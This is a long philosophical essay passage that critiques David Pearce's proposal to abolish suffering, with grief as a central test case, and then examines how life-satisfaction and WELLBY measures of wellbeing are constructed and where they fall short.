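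It is not even clear that the rats are happy. Pearce now says that scientists should probably have called the brain's "pleasure centres" desire centres, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting something and liking it depend on partly different brain systems. The 1995 plan aimed to increase the capacity for wellbeing a hundredfold, partly by multiplying the dopamine cells in the same reward system, but more of these cells might make people want more without enjoying it more. In the interview with Raal, Pearce instead says the mu-opioid system is most involved in how pleasant experience is, and complains that its link with addiction has held back research.

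The second route is a drug. Pearce was encouraged by tuberculosis patients in the 1950s who became unusually happy after several weeks on iproniazid, apparently without needing increasing doses. He thought the delay was an advantage, since people binge on drugs that reward them immediately, and crack cocaine would do far less harm if its rush came ten days late.

He regards drugs as a stopgap and prefers the third route, editing the genes that influence a person's hedonic set point, the level of mood to which she tends to return. Some people already have a very high set point without being manic, and he wants everyone to be born with one at least as high. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, a person with a higher set point still lives in the real world. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) adds that, intuitively, she would keep most of her values,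 memories and preferences. This is a long way off. According to Pearce and Raal, companies in the United States were offering to screen embryos for intelligence by September 2025, but none offered to screen them for mood.

### From −10 and +10 to +70 and +100

An animal that felt equally blissful whatever happened would soon starve or burn itself. Pearce therefore wants "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss, in which mood still rises and falls with events but never becomes unpleasant. He argues that changes in feeling, rather than its absolute level, guide behaviour. For example, nerves that report an injury could connect to brain cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. A person with her hand on a hot stove would move it to feel better, though she would never feel bad.

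Pearce rates human experience today from −10 to +10, where zero is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Engineered people would range from +70 to +100. The figures don't come from any measurement, and Pearce uses them loosely. He says that life at +70 would be orders of magnitude richer than today's best moments, although 70 is only seven times 10.

If we stretch the old range evenly over the new one, each present mood has a counterpart:

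new mood = 85 + 1.5 × old mood

Today's neutral mood becomes +85 and today's worst agony becomes +70. The new range, from +70 to +100, is 30 points wide and the old one 20, so there is more room for contrast. Someone who wanted to maximise pleasure would ask why anyone should ever be at +70 when +100 is possible. Pearce's answer about guidance is practical, and it would no longer apply if machines could keep people safe. An abolitionist can accept +70 because nothing in the range is unpleasant. A range from 0 to +10 would abolish suffering equally well. Raising the range to +70 and above is for a separate aim, which Pearce calls superhappiness.

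### A parent at +72

Suppose an engineered mother at +95 hears that her daughter has died and falls to +72. By the formula above, this corresponds to a fall today from +6.7, which is great happiness, to −8.7, which is near the bottom of the scale. Is she grieving if she is still at +72?

There is a good case that she is grieving. She has lost 23 of the 25 points she could lose. She may stop working, lose interest in what she enjoyed yesterday and think constantly about her daughter, whom she desperately wants back. A scale without negative numbers can still register an important change, as the Kelvin scale does when water freezes. If Cholbi is right that grief is a process of attending to a relationship that cannot go on as before, it does not obviously require a negative score.

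But the mother feels her mood rather than reading it from a scale, and at +72 she feels far better than any parent today feels on the day a child is born. If a friend asked how she was, she could truthfully say that she felt wonderful, though less wonderful than yesterday. Losing a pleasure is also different from being in pain. When a concert ends early, the audience may enjoy the evening less without being sad. The daughter's death is terrible, rather than just a smaller good than her life was, and the mother has no terrible feelings.

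If a fall of 23 points felt dreadful to someone used to +95, as a defender of Pearce might argue, Pearce's proposal would not have abolished suffering. The philosopher Michael Brady defines suffering, roughly, as an unpleasant experience that the person minds, in the sense of wanting it to stop. By this definition, the mother is suffering if her state is unpleasant and she minds it. If she doesn't mind it, her state seems to lack something that grief has.

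Pearce's best reply is that the mother minds her daughter's death, not her own mood. Grieving people chiefly want the dead person back, and they can want this wholeheartedly whatever they are feeling. On this account the mother keeps her longing, attention and loyalty, and loses only her sorrow. That is much more than the Super-resilient keep, and it would be unfair to say she did not love her daughter. Whether to call her state grief is partly a question of how we use the word. But the sorrow was fitting, and if feeling it is part of taking in a death, as Moller argued in *Love and Death*, she also loses some understanding of what has happened.

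Pearce rejects the demand that feelings should fit their objects. He says that happiness needs no more justification than an experience of redness does, and that if people ought to mourn the past for its own sake, they ought to mourn the mourning too, without end. Neither reply is convincing. An experience of redness isn't about anything in the way that a mother's feelings are about her daughter. The regress doesn't follow either, because someone can think that a death merits sorrow without thinking that the sorrow merits more. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Pearce writes that we want to feel we are "happy for good reasons", and he plans to preserve this link between feelings and their objects. If good reasons matter for happiness, it is hard to see why they should not matter for sorrow.

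### The alien civilisation

Pearce asks us to imagine meeting an alien civilisation that ended suffering long ago and lives on gradients of lifelong bliss. He and Raal agree that hardly anyone would urge the aliens to bring back the horrors of their past. If we would not restore suffering there, Pearce thinks, our reluctance to end it here must be status quo bias. He used to believe that moral disagreement was the main obstacle to abolition, but now thinks it is this bias.

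The argument works well against anyone who says that torture or severe depression makes the world better. It is less effective for grief, because the question covers every kind of suffering at once. Suppose an alien couple stayed radiantly happy on the day their child died. We would not force misery on them, and it would hardly be our business to do so, but we might still think, with regret, that something was missing from their lives.

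Declining to introduce something bad also differs from removing something that people already value. Someone who would never seek out a bad-tempered friend may still refuse to exchange an old friend with a terrible temper for a more agreeable stranger. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things they already have, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. If Cohen is right, a widower who wants to keep his capacity for sorrow is not necessarily biased, because he values it as part of his own life, while the aliens have no such capacity to lose.

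This reply applies only to people who already exist, but Pearce's favourite method would change people who don't yet exist. A child not yet conceived has no capacity for grief to give up. If her parents could choose a high set point for her and chose an ordinary one, they would be introducing suffering, much as in the alien case. They might say they want her to be able to mourn with them at her grandmother's funeral, but that seems a weak reason if the ordinary set point also brings a serious risk of depression.

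Pearce insists that nobody will be forced to be happy, and reasonably asks whether people attached to the old ways would have any right to make others suffer. But children can't consent to their genes, and he predicts in the same work that later societies may outlaw deliberately re-creating today's normal consciousness as cruel. He also expects that nobody who had known the new states would give them up, so people might keep the freedom to be sad but never use it.

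### Pleasure and meaning

Critics of Pearce often say that meaning matters more than happiness. He replies that pleasure produces meaning, since people with severe depression usually find their lives empty and more intensely pleasurable experiences seem more meaningful. He concludes that a superhappy world would also be full of meaning.

Some evidence links pleasure to a sense of meaning. Laura King and her colleagues found in 2006 that putting people in a good mood makes them rate their lives as more meaningful. But in a survey of about 400 American adults that Roy Baumeister and his colleagues published in 2013, people who reported more worry and stress reported more meaning and less happiness. Pleasure may be one cause of a sense of meaning among others.

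A sense of meaning can also be mistaken. In the forum discussion *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, Pearce points out that people in a manic state find life "indiscriminately meaningful". This shows, as he intends, that meaning doesn't depend on a contrast with suffering, but it also shows that anything can feel significant. A manic patient can find a bus timetable profound when it isn't. If the mother at +72 finds every moment meaningful, she will need some other way to tell that her daughter's funeral matters more than lunch. Pearce could give her gradients of significance too, but her sense of meaning would then have to peak on the day of the funeral, when her mood was near its lowest, so it would no longer rise and fall with her pleasure.

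### Defences of suffering

Friedrich Nietzsche would probably have rejected the aliens' proposal. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he mocked people who wanted to abolish suffering, and claimed that the discipline of great suffering had produced every advance of humanity so far. In *The Gay Science* he called happiness and unhappiness twins who grow tall together or stay small together. He was generalising from a few exceptional people, and suffering ruins many others who never write about it. More interestingly, he thought that greatness consists partly in overcoming resistance. But resistance need not hurt, as an absorbed climber shows, and a mountain would offer just as much of it to someone whose mood never fell below +70.

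*If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, an unsigned reply to Pearce, offers a quick way to dismiss such views. On its account, nobody who vividly understood what large-scale suffering is like could go on preferring it, so anyone who seems to prefer it has not really imagined it. This may be true of people who praise agony without having felt it, but it is not true of Freud, who knew his pain very well when he refused stronger drugs, or of bereaved people who would refuse a pill in the middle of their grief.

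In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), Brady argues that people need suffering to develop virtues such as courage, patience and compassion, and that some forms of suffering, such as remorse, can themselves be virtuous responses. He also thinks suffering helps people communicate, since painless remorse would hardly convince a victim. An abolitionist can answer that many of these virtues are valuable because the world is dangerous, and that nobody would infect children with a disease to make them patient. Remorse is harder to replace, because a culprit whose welfare fell from +95 to +75 might apologise and make amends, but his victim could reasonably resent how good he still felt.

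In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report on using medicine to improve healthy people, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that mood-brightening drugs would keep people cheerful when they ought to be troubled. It recalled how Saint Augustine held back his tears when his mother died and was troubled that he grieved so much, and it asked whether he should have taken a drug to ease his grief. The Council feared that people who suffer less than they should may not give the dead the importance they deserve. It also valued discontent, because people who are always pleased with themselves have no reason to improve, but it said there is nothing noble about major depression.

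Much of this criticism is aimed at a drug that makes people feel well whatever happens, which Pearce doesn't want either. His engineered people could be dissatisfied with their work at +80 and improve it to reach +90. He also argues that higher dopamine function makes people more motivated and interested in more things. The Council's concern about the dead is harder to answer, for the same reasons as in the mother's case.

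### *Brave New World* and getting stuck

Critics of Pearce's programme usually cite Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) as a warning. Its citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel low, and the state conditions them from infancy to be content with their place in a rigid caste system. In one scene John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation, weeps beside his dying mother while children play in the ward, where they have been brought to learn not to fear death. A nurse gives them chocolate éclairs so that his grief will not undo the lesson. John later tells one of the world's rulers that he claims the right to be unhappy.

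Pearce remarks to Raal that Huxley presented soma as shallow and flawed, and Raal regrets that this made the idea easy to ridicule. A better drug might raise people's mood without dulling them. They have a point, since most of what is horrible in the novel has other causes. The state grows people in bottles, stunts some of them on purpose and bans serious art and science. None of this follows from a high hedonic set point. But the children with the éclairs learned to feel nothing about death without taking soma, and children might learn the same indifference by accident in a society where nobody could be sad.

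Huxley's world has also stopped changing, because nobody in it wants anything else. If humanity made itself blissful, it might get stuck in a condition that was better than ours but far from the best. Pearce answers this worry in *Objections*, a set of replies attached to the manifesto. He says that even a badly flawed paradise would be much better than what we have. He adds that societies that avoid biotechnology can get stuck too, and he thinks people today are stuck without noticing. He also argues that the worry fits drugged contentment, or a rat pressing a lever for pleasure, better than it fits his plan, since people with more dopamine would be keener on novelty.

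The first reply assumes that happiness matters most. Someone who also values sorrow or understanding could see a blissful society without them as a trap, because nobody inside would want to leave. The last reply is better, but it depends on uncertain neuroscience, and Pearce says only that the danger would diminish. A cautious abolitionist could first test the change on volunteers and make sure it was reversible, which is easier with a drug than with inherited genes.

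### Whether a fall in pleasure could replace pain

In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?*, Pearce and Bastian (2020) disagree mostly about psychology. Bastian, a psychologist, agrees that we should abolish suffering if we could, but he doubts that we can. He argues that pain and panic act as alarms, and that a drop in pleasure could not replace them. A sudden pain makes someone jump out of the way of a car, whereas finding a walk slightly less pleasant might not.

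The surgeon Paul Brand's experience supports him. Brand treated people whose leprosy had destroyed their sense of pain, so they badly injured their hands and feet without noticing. He built gloves with sensors that used sounds or lights to warn them of damaging pressure. When patients wanted to finish a job, they ignored the warnings or switched them off. Electric shocks worked better, but patients disconnected those too. Sounds and lights are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, whereas a fall of 25 points under Pearce's proposal would at least be felt as a loss. But people often put up with less pleasure to finish something, and a fall powerful enough to override every other aim might be very hard to distinguish from pain.

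Bastian (2018) gives two further reasons for doubt in *The Other Side of Happiness*. People adapt to pleasures, so life in a luxury resort would soon be dull. They also enjoy things by contrast, as a hot bath is best after cold water. Pearce accepts that people are like this now, but adaptation is one of the mechanisms he wants to change. His reply about contrast is that some people have been depressed all their lives, and nobody would tell them that they aren't really suffering because they have no happiness to compare it with. This seems decisive against the strongest version of the claim that enjoyment depends on contrast.

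Bastian's experimental evidence comes from researchers at Ohio State University, who gave 167 students either 1,000 mg of the painkiller paracetamol or a placebo. An hour later, they showed the students forty pictures that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Students given the painkiller reacted less strongly to both the unpleasant and the pleasant pictures. Their judgements of how much blue was in the pictures did not change, so the drug seems to have dulled their feelings in particular. Bastian concludes that reducing pain is just as likely to reduce pleasure. The experiment is good evidence about one dose of one drug, but it doesn't show that every way of reducing pain also reduces pleasure.

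### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, is the best-known counterexample. She was in her mid-sixties when doctors noticed that she needed almost no painkillers after an operation that is usually very painful. In 2019, researchers including James Cox of University College London reported that she had two unusual genetic variants affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is made by the body and acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and she had unusually high levels of it. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had brought up a family and held down a job, so a person can evidently have very little pain or anxiety and still live a full life.

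Her condition also has drawbacks. She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her skin. One of her hips had degenerated badly before anyone knew anything was wrong. She had long been forgetful and would lose words mid-sentence. Others who feel no pain have fared much worse. In 2006 Cox and his colleagues described families in northern Pakistan with a different mutation. They had first heard of a boy there, a street performer who put knives through his arms and who died before he turned fourteen after jumping off a roof.

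Cameron is one person with a rare combination of variants. She lives in a country with good hospitals, and most people around her can feel pain and warn her of danger, which is help that a whole population like her would not have. The questionnaires covered only symptoms over the previous two weeks. They don't show how she grieves or that she never has an unpleasant feeling, still less that her experience resembles +70. Her case makes it much more believable that gene editing could greatly reduce suffering in some people, but it isn't evidence about whether a mind with nothing below zero would work, or whether it would miss anything.

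### Negative utilitarianism and hedonium

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks the overriding moral aim is to reduce suffering. In the strict version of this view, happiness matters only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. Pearce illustrates the difference with Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose delights depend on the torment of one child in a basement. Pearce would refuse this arrangement, but a classical utilitarian has to accept it if the delights are great enough.

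The standard objection dates from 1958, when the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a negative utilitarian ruler ought to destroy the world painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. The objection applies even to a near-perfect world. Suppose a civilisation contains a million units of pleasure and one pinprick, worth one unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian scores it at 999,999 and an empty world at zero, but a negative utilitarian counts only the pinprick and therefore prefers the empty world.

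Pearce says he would press a switch that ended all suffering, even if it ended all life. In practice, he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life because people need to feel safe. He makes a similar point about the pinprick, which he says would be much less bad than the dread of being destroyed. That dread is a good reason not to announce such a policy, but it is no reason to spare a civilisation that could be destroyed without warning. He admits that his reply needs more work.

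Pearce also argues that classical utilitarianism is no safer. If the aim is the greatest total pleasure, people are an inefficient way to produce it. A classical utilitarian with enough power should turn all matter and energy, including everyone now alive, into hedonium, an imaginary substance that produces as much pure bliss as possible, and should spread the conversion outwards at nearly the speed of light. Pearce suggests that this appeals to almost no one partly because the bliss would not be theirs.

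This counter-argument succeeds against classical utilitarians but doesn't rescue negative utilitarianism. The two theories could both be wrong, and both require pushing one quantity as far as it will go. Pearce prefers a universe of hedonium to one without life. His tiebreaker allows this because neither universe contains any suffering. He then proposes a compromise in which a blissful civilisation survives in a bubble surrounded by hedonium. Total pleasure would be very close to the maximum. Most people would be relieved to live in the bubble, but a strict maximiser would have a reason to convert it too.

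Abolitionism does not depend on a particular moral theory. Pearce often points out that surgeons adopted anaesthesia without first agreeing on one. Someone who thinks that rights or love matter as much as suffering can still want to end involuntary suffering, but would refuse to do it by killing those who suffer.

### Extreme suffering and all suffering

A person could support most of what Pearce wants while rejecting his final goal. They could aim to ensure that nobody falls below −5 on his scale, below zero, or below +70. Even the first aim would end agony, terror and the worst depression, and very little in the case for suffering counts against it. The Council sees no nobility in crippling despair. Bastian strongly favours relieving trauma and excessive grief, but objects to removing people's ability to feel any pain at all.

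Pearce's plan starts with the most urgent cases. He says that preventing cruelty and relieving pain are easier and more important than perfecting paradise. An abolitionist and an admirer of Brady could therefore fund the same research into severe pain and depression for many years. They would disagree about what to fund only when someone proposed to remove disappointment, remorse and ordinary sadness as well.

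Grief is hard to place on either side of this line. Grief for a dead child is among the worst things people feel, so a floor at −5 might change it more than any other grief, yet most people would also think it the most fitting. One answer is to limit how long such pain lasts and leave its depth alone for a while, as doctors already do when they wait before diagnosing prolonged grief disorder. Another is to let the bereaved decide. A mother at −9 may be unable to decide, but she could say in advance how much help she would want, and a drug that wore off would let her change her mind.

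## What wellbeing scores measure and what they miss

Pearce's scale from −10 to +10 is a convenient way to talk about feelings, but a bereaved mother cannot tell by introspection that she is at −9. Researchers who want a number have to ask people questions, and what they learn depends on whether they ask about the present moment, life as a whole or something else.

### How researchers produce the scores

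A hedonist would ideally want a record of how pleasant every moment of a person's life was. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin set out conditions under which the value of an experience is the sum of its moments. If u(t) is how good a person feels at time t, her total between times a and b is

U = ∫ₐᵇ u(t) dt

In practice, researchers sample moments. They prompt a person on her phone at random times to rate her current mood, then multiply her average rating by the length of the period to estimate the total.

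Kahneman did not trust memory as a measure of wellbeing. In 2003 he, Donald Redelmeier and Joel Katz published a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients. For about half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than the rest of the procedure. These patients went through more discomfort, yet they remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. Suppose the pain was 8 out of 10 for ten minutes, which adds up to 80. Three more minutes at 3 bring the total to 89, so the longer procedure is worse if we add up the moments, even though patients remember it more favourably.

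Adding up moments also requires a zero point that represents a neutral experience. On a mood scale from 0 to 10 where 5 is neutral, an unpleasant hour at 3 should count as −2, not +3. Life satisfaction scores have the same problem when someone uses them to compare saving lives with improving them. Ten more years at 7 are worth 70 WELLBYs if a life at 0 is neutral for the person living it, but only 20 if the neutral point is 5.

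Interrupting people all day to ask how they feel is a nuisance, so Kahneman and others developed the Day Reconstruction Method. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. According to Plant, this takes about 40 minutes, whereas a question about life satisfaction takes 30 seconds or less.

The usual question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". A common alternative is the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives between the worst and the best possible for them. Both answers are judgements, and they can differ a good deal from mood. Plant quotes two examples from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. A gloomy philosopher might be satisfied with life because their work seems worthwhile, and people in a small town might lead pleasant lives but be dissatisfied because they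 long for the city.

Some surveys also cover purpose. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how far they feel that the things they do are worthwhile. Researchers often call this eudaimonic wellbeing, after Aristotle's word for flourishing. But Aristotle meant rational activity in accordance with virtue, and a fraudster may find his work very worthwhile without acting virtuously. Plant doubts that Aristotle would have treated a belief that one's life is meaningful as much evidence of such activity.

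Composite indices combine several kinds of information into one number. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income. Other indices also include survey answers.

### The price of a WELLBY

HM Treasury's 2021 guidance values one WELLBY, a unit of life satisfaction, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end is consistent with the value that officials already gave to a year of good health, and the upper end comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

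If a programme raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is worth £2,600 per person each year (0.2 × £13,000). At £13,000 per WELLBY, the 4-WELLBY gap between the two widowers is worth £52,000 before discounting.

HM Treasury has no standard monetary value for changes in mood or sense of purpose. For brief pleasures such as a trip to the cinema, it suggests measuring how people feel at the time, because these pleasures will probably not affect life satisfaction scores unless people are surveyed very soon afterwards.

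Officials can still use the 2021 value. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for its latest value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance. Reeves cited the 2021 document and announced no update. In *Wellbeing and the Budget*, the World Wellbeing Movement calls the guidance robust but complains that it is "used in a limited and inconsistent way".

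### Whether the steps are even

HM Treasury notes that wellbeing studies typically assume that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. Numerical answers don't by themselves justify this assumption, because they may be only ordinal, which means that a higher number indicates a better state but not how much better. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that this problem casts doubt on much of what researchers believe about happiness.

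Suppose the three people in one village rate their wellbeing at 7, 7 and 7, and the three in another rate theirs at 4, 6 and 9. The first village has the higher mean, at 7 against about 6.3. But perhaps life at 9 is so much better than life at 8 that a 9 ought to count as 12. Everyone's rank stays the same, but the second village's mean rises to about 7.3, which is now higher than the first's.

Stretching the scale cannot reverse every comparison. If the second village had answered 4, 6 and 7, nobody in it would have scored higher than anybody in the first, and no stretching could put it ahead. Bond and Lang point out that even these clear cases are uncertain when the scale is coarse, because people who give the same answer may feel differently. Many American studies offer only "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and a person who chooses "very happy" may be anything from cheerful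 to ecstatic. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using stretches they considered plausible.

Their critics dispute that this is plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik reanalysed German survey data in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) and found that reversing the effects of almost all the variables they studied was either impossible or would require people to use the scale very unevenly. In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (and Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), Plant offered a reason to think people use the scale evenly. Respondents want researchers to understand their answers, and the most obvious way to read a scale from 0 to 10 is to treat its steps as equal. Respondents and researchers can therefore settle on the same reading without discussing it, as two people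 who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main station.

People's behaviour provides some support for treating the steps on a satisfaction scale as equal. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that the less satisfied people were with their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods, the more likely they were to leave them, and the relationship was close to linear. Plant cites this work against the suggestion that people use the scale only to say whether their lives pass or fail. It is weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because that would follow only if the chance of leaving a job rises evenly with how bad the job feels, and nobody has an independent measure of the feeling to check this.

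Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing medians, as Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022. The middle person answers 7 in the first village and 6 in the second, and stretching the scale can't change which is higher. But a WELLBY total is a sum, so it depends on the size of every step. Raising two people from 7 to 8 for a year produces 2 WELLBYs, and raising one person from 2 to 3 for a year produces 1. If a step near the bottom is worth three near the top, helping the one person does more good. We can be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives, but much less confident about choices like this one.

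### People who use the scale differently

Two sisters who are equally content with their lives might rate them 7 and 9 out of 10 because one reserves a 10 for perfection. Such differences in how people use the scale would cancel out in a large survey if they were random, but they may vary with age, education or culture.

Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Jiannan Zhou tested whether people use wellbeing scales differently in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They gave about 3,350 online workers questions that should have had the same answer for everyone, so any differences had to come from how people used the scale. The differences were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed some standard findings about wellbeing but not others.

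If one of two sisters always rates her wellbeing two points lower than the other, following them both over time will still measure each sister's change accurately. But it doesn't help if a point represents a bigger improvement for one sister than for the other. If one never answers below 5 or above 8 and the other uses the whole scale, the same improvement might raise the first sister's answer by one point and the second's by three. HM Treasury's method would then value the first sister's gain at £13,000 a year and the second's at £39,000.

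### After an accident

Suppose a keen runner loses a leg. He rates his life at 8 before the accident, 3 soon afterwards and 7 three years later. He may have recovered, and enjoy his friends and work as much as he ever did. He may instead have changed his standard, and be satisfied with a life that would once have disappointed him. Or he may only be using the numbers differently. Now that he knows how bad life can be, he keeps the bottom of the scale for the weeks in hospital, and gives a 7 to a life he would once have rated 5.

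Whether a changed standard makes the score misleading depends on the theory of welfare. According to the life satisfaction theory, a man who asks less of life and is satisfied with it is better off. A hedonist would want to know whether he also feels better, and Sen would want to know why he asks less and whether he could have had more. Supporters of all three views should agree that the score is wrong if only the meaning of the numbers has changed.

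Mark Fabian calls this last problem scale norming. In *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction scale data for welfare analysis* (2022), he argues that people who would say their lives are improving might still give the same answer year after year. A government that relied on those answers would conclude that it had not helped them. Sceptics could attribute much of the earlier evidence for shifts in how people use the scale to people misremembering how they used to feel. Fabian ran two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, designed to make that explanation unconvincing, and again found evidence of scale norming. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up scores over many years. To correct the runner's 7, however, we would also need to know how far his own scale had shifted.

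Asking people how they feel now can help show whether they have recovered emotionally or only changed their standards, because the answer depends less on those standards. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues prompted kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people to report their moods during the day. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected that they would be. This suggests a real recovery, unless the patients had also begun to use the mood scale differently. But recovery is not universal. In 2007 Richard Lucas used surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain for years, and found that life satisfaction fell after the onset of a long-term disability and recovered very little.

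If the runner stays at 7, each later year without his leg counts as a loss of one WELLBY, or £13,000. He might gladly give up far more than that to run again. A defender of the score could say that he overestimates how much happier he would be, but he may be right about his happiness and want his leg back for other reasons.

### Choosing something other than happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. They put hypothetical choices to about 2,700 people, including a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed only six. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought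 would give them more happiness or life satisfaction.

The option people said they would choose was the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time on average, though this varied widely with the choice and how the researchers asked about it. Among people who expected the same effect on their happiness, those who expected an option to give them more purpose, control over their lives, family happiness or social status were more likely to choose it. Poor forecasting cannot explain the mismatches, because the researchers compared people's choices with those people's forecasts, not with how happy they later became.

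Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the same four researchers also studied a real one. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The students also rated how happy and how satisfied they expected to be in each programme, and described features such as its prestige. Their rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between these features from those implied by their expected happiness. Expected life satisfaction matched the rankings more closely than expected happiness did.

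Economists who think of welfare as getting what one prefers can take these results as a direct criticism of wellbeing scores. If a student prefers the more prestigious hospital even though she knows she will be less happy there, a score that falls when she goes there leaves out something she wanted. HM Treasury does not expect wellbeing values to match what people say they would pay, unless their preferences align perfectly with maximising their own wellbeing. In one of its examples, the WELLBY method values the harm of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, while a survey of what customers said they would pay gives £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that the gap may partly reflect the difference between living through a flood and imagining one.

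A hedonist can accept all of these results, and also that some people refuse to enter the experience machine, because people do not always choose what is best for them. For example, a student who chooses a hospital near her sick father may be giving up some of her own welfare for his sake.

### Weighing one good against another

If happiness and satisfaction leave things out, the missing goods can be added to an index, but it is hard to decide how much each should count. Suppose one region scores 9 for health and 5 for schooling, and another scores 6 and 9. With equal weights, the second region leads by 7.5 to 7. If health counts double, the first leads by about 7.7 to 7.

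Giving every item in a wellbeing index equal weight is itself a judgement that the items matter equally. A statistician could instead give the most weight to the items that best predict life satisfaction. The index would then ignore any good that has no effect on satisfaction, even though the reason for building it was to include such goods.

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot tried to weight aspects of wellbeing by people's own preferences. They listed more than a hundred aspects drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options. Each choice traded improvements in one to three aspects against losses in one to three others, and respondents said whether they preferred their choice slightly, somewhat or much. An aspect received a high weight if people would give up a lot to improve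 it.

Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, which gives some support to the use of wellbeing scores. Aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values also had high weights. This is good evidence that people would not accept an index made up only of feelings, though the survey again asked about hypothetical options.

Turning such answers into an index requires further assumptions. The items should not overlap, or the index will count some things twice. The amount of pleasure in someone's life and her not feeling anxious, for example, clearly overlap. The weights also have no common unit, so even with perfect data, the index could show whether one woman's life had improved by her own standards, but not whether she was better off than her neighbour or had gained more than he had. A finance minister deciding whom to help needs both comparisons.

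Averaging everyone's weights would make the index usable and spare each person from answering hundreds of questions. ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire about stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, does this by applying one set of values from the general population to everybody. But someone who cares nothing for achievement would then score lower for lacking it. Averaging therefore loses the advantage of using preferences, which was that each person would judge her own life.

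The longer list also includes items such as income equality in a person's country and how much humanity does things worthy of pride. People may care deeply about these, but, like the recovery of Parfit's sick stranger, they may make no difference to how well those people's own lives go. We cannot use a survey of preferences to decide which items to leave out for that reason.

### Plant's assessment

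Plant (2025) concludes that life satisfaction would not be the ideal measure of welfare even if surveys could capture it. Hedonists care about all of a person's pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and feeling satisfied with one's life is only one of them. The measure suits the life satisfaction theory of welfare, but Plant thinks that theory is false because it allows people to perfect their lives by changing their standards. If an objective list theory or another desire theory is correct, it would be a surprising coincidence for satisfaction to be the ideal measure.

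Plant would still use the scores while looking for something better. They are cheap to collect, and they let people judge their lives by their own standards. Theories of welfare also tend to agree broadly about which lives are going well. An unemployed man in constant pain is doing badly according to almost any of them, and he will usually say he is dissatisfied. Plant knows of no analysis of how priorities would change if governments aimed at happiness instead of satisfaction, so it is unclear how much the difference matters in practice.

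Haybron's objections to life satisfaction are a bigger problem for this modest use than Plant allows. Haybron doubts that most people have a settled way of combining work, love and health into one judgement, so he expects the result to be largely arbitrary. He also thinks that being satisfied with your life means finding it good enough, which even someone who thought her life was going badly might do because it could be worse. Plant replies that if people are the authorities on their own lives, they can judge them however they like. This is a reasonable defence of the life satisfaction theory, but Plant rejects that theory. Plant values the scores as evidence of something else, and an arbitrary judgement is poor evidence even if people are entitled to make it.

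### What a perfect survey would still leave out

Better research could reduce many of these problems. Researchers could correct for the sisters' different scales and find out whether the runner's 7 reflects his mood, his standards or his use of numbers. Babies and people with severe dementia cannot fill in a questionnaire, but a careful observer can learn something about their feelings. Better methods would not help to measure their life satisfaction, though. A baby, for example, has no view about how her life as a whole is going.

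The scores would miss other things even if everyone could answer and nobody made mistakes. Nozick's deceived daughter would rate her life highly, and so would a woman whose family really loved her. Both would be accurately reporting how satisfied they were. If the second woman's life is better, the difference lies in how their families behave when they are not there, and no question about the women's own feelings could reveal it. Asking the daughter whether her family loves her would not help either, because she would sincerely say yes.

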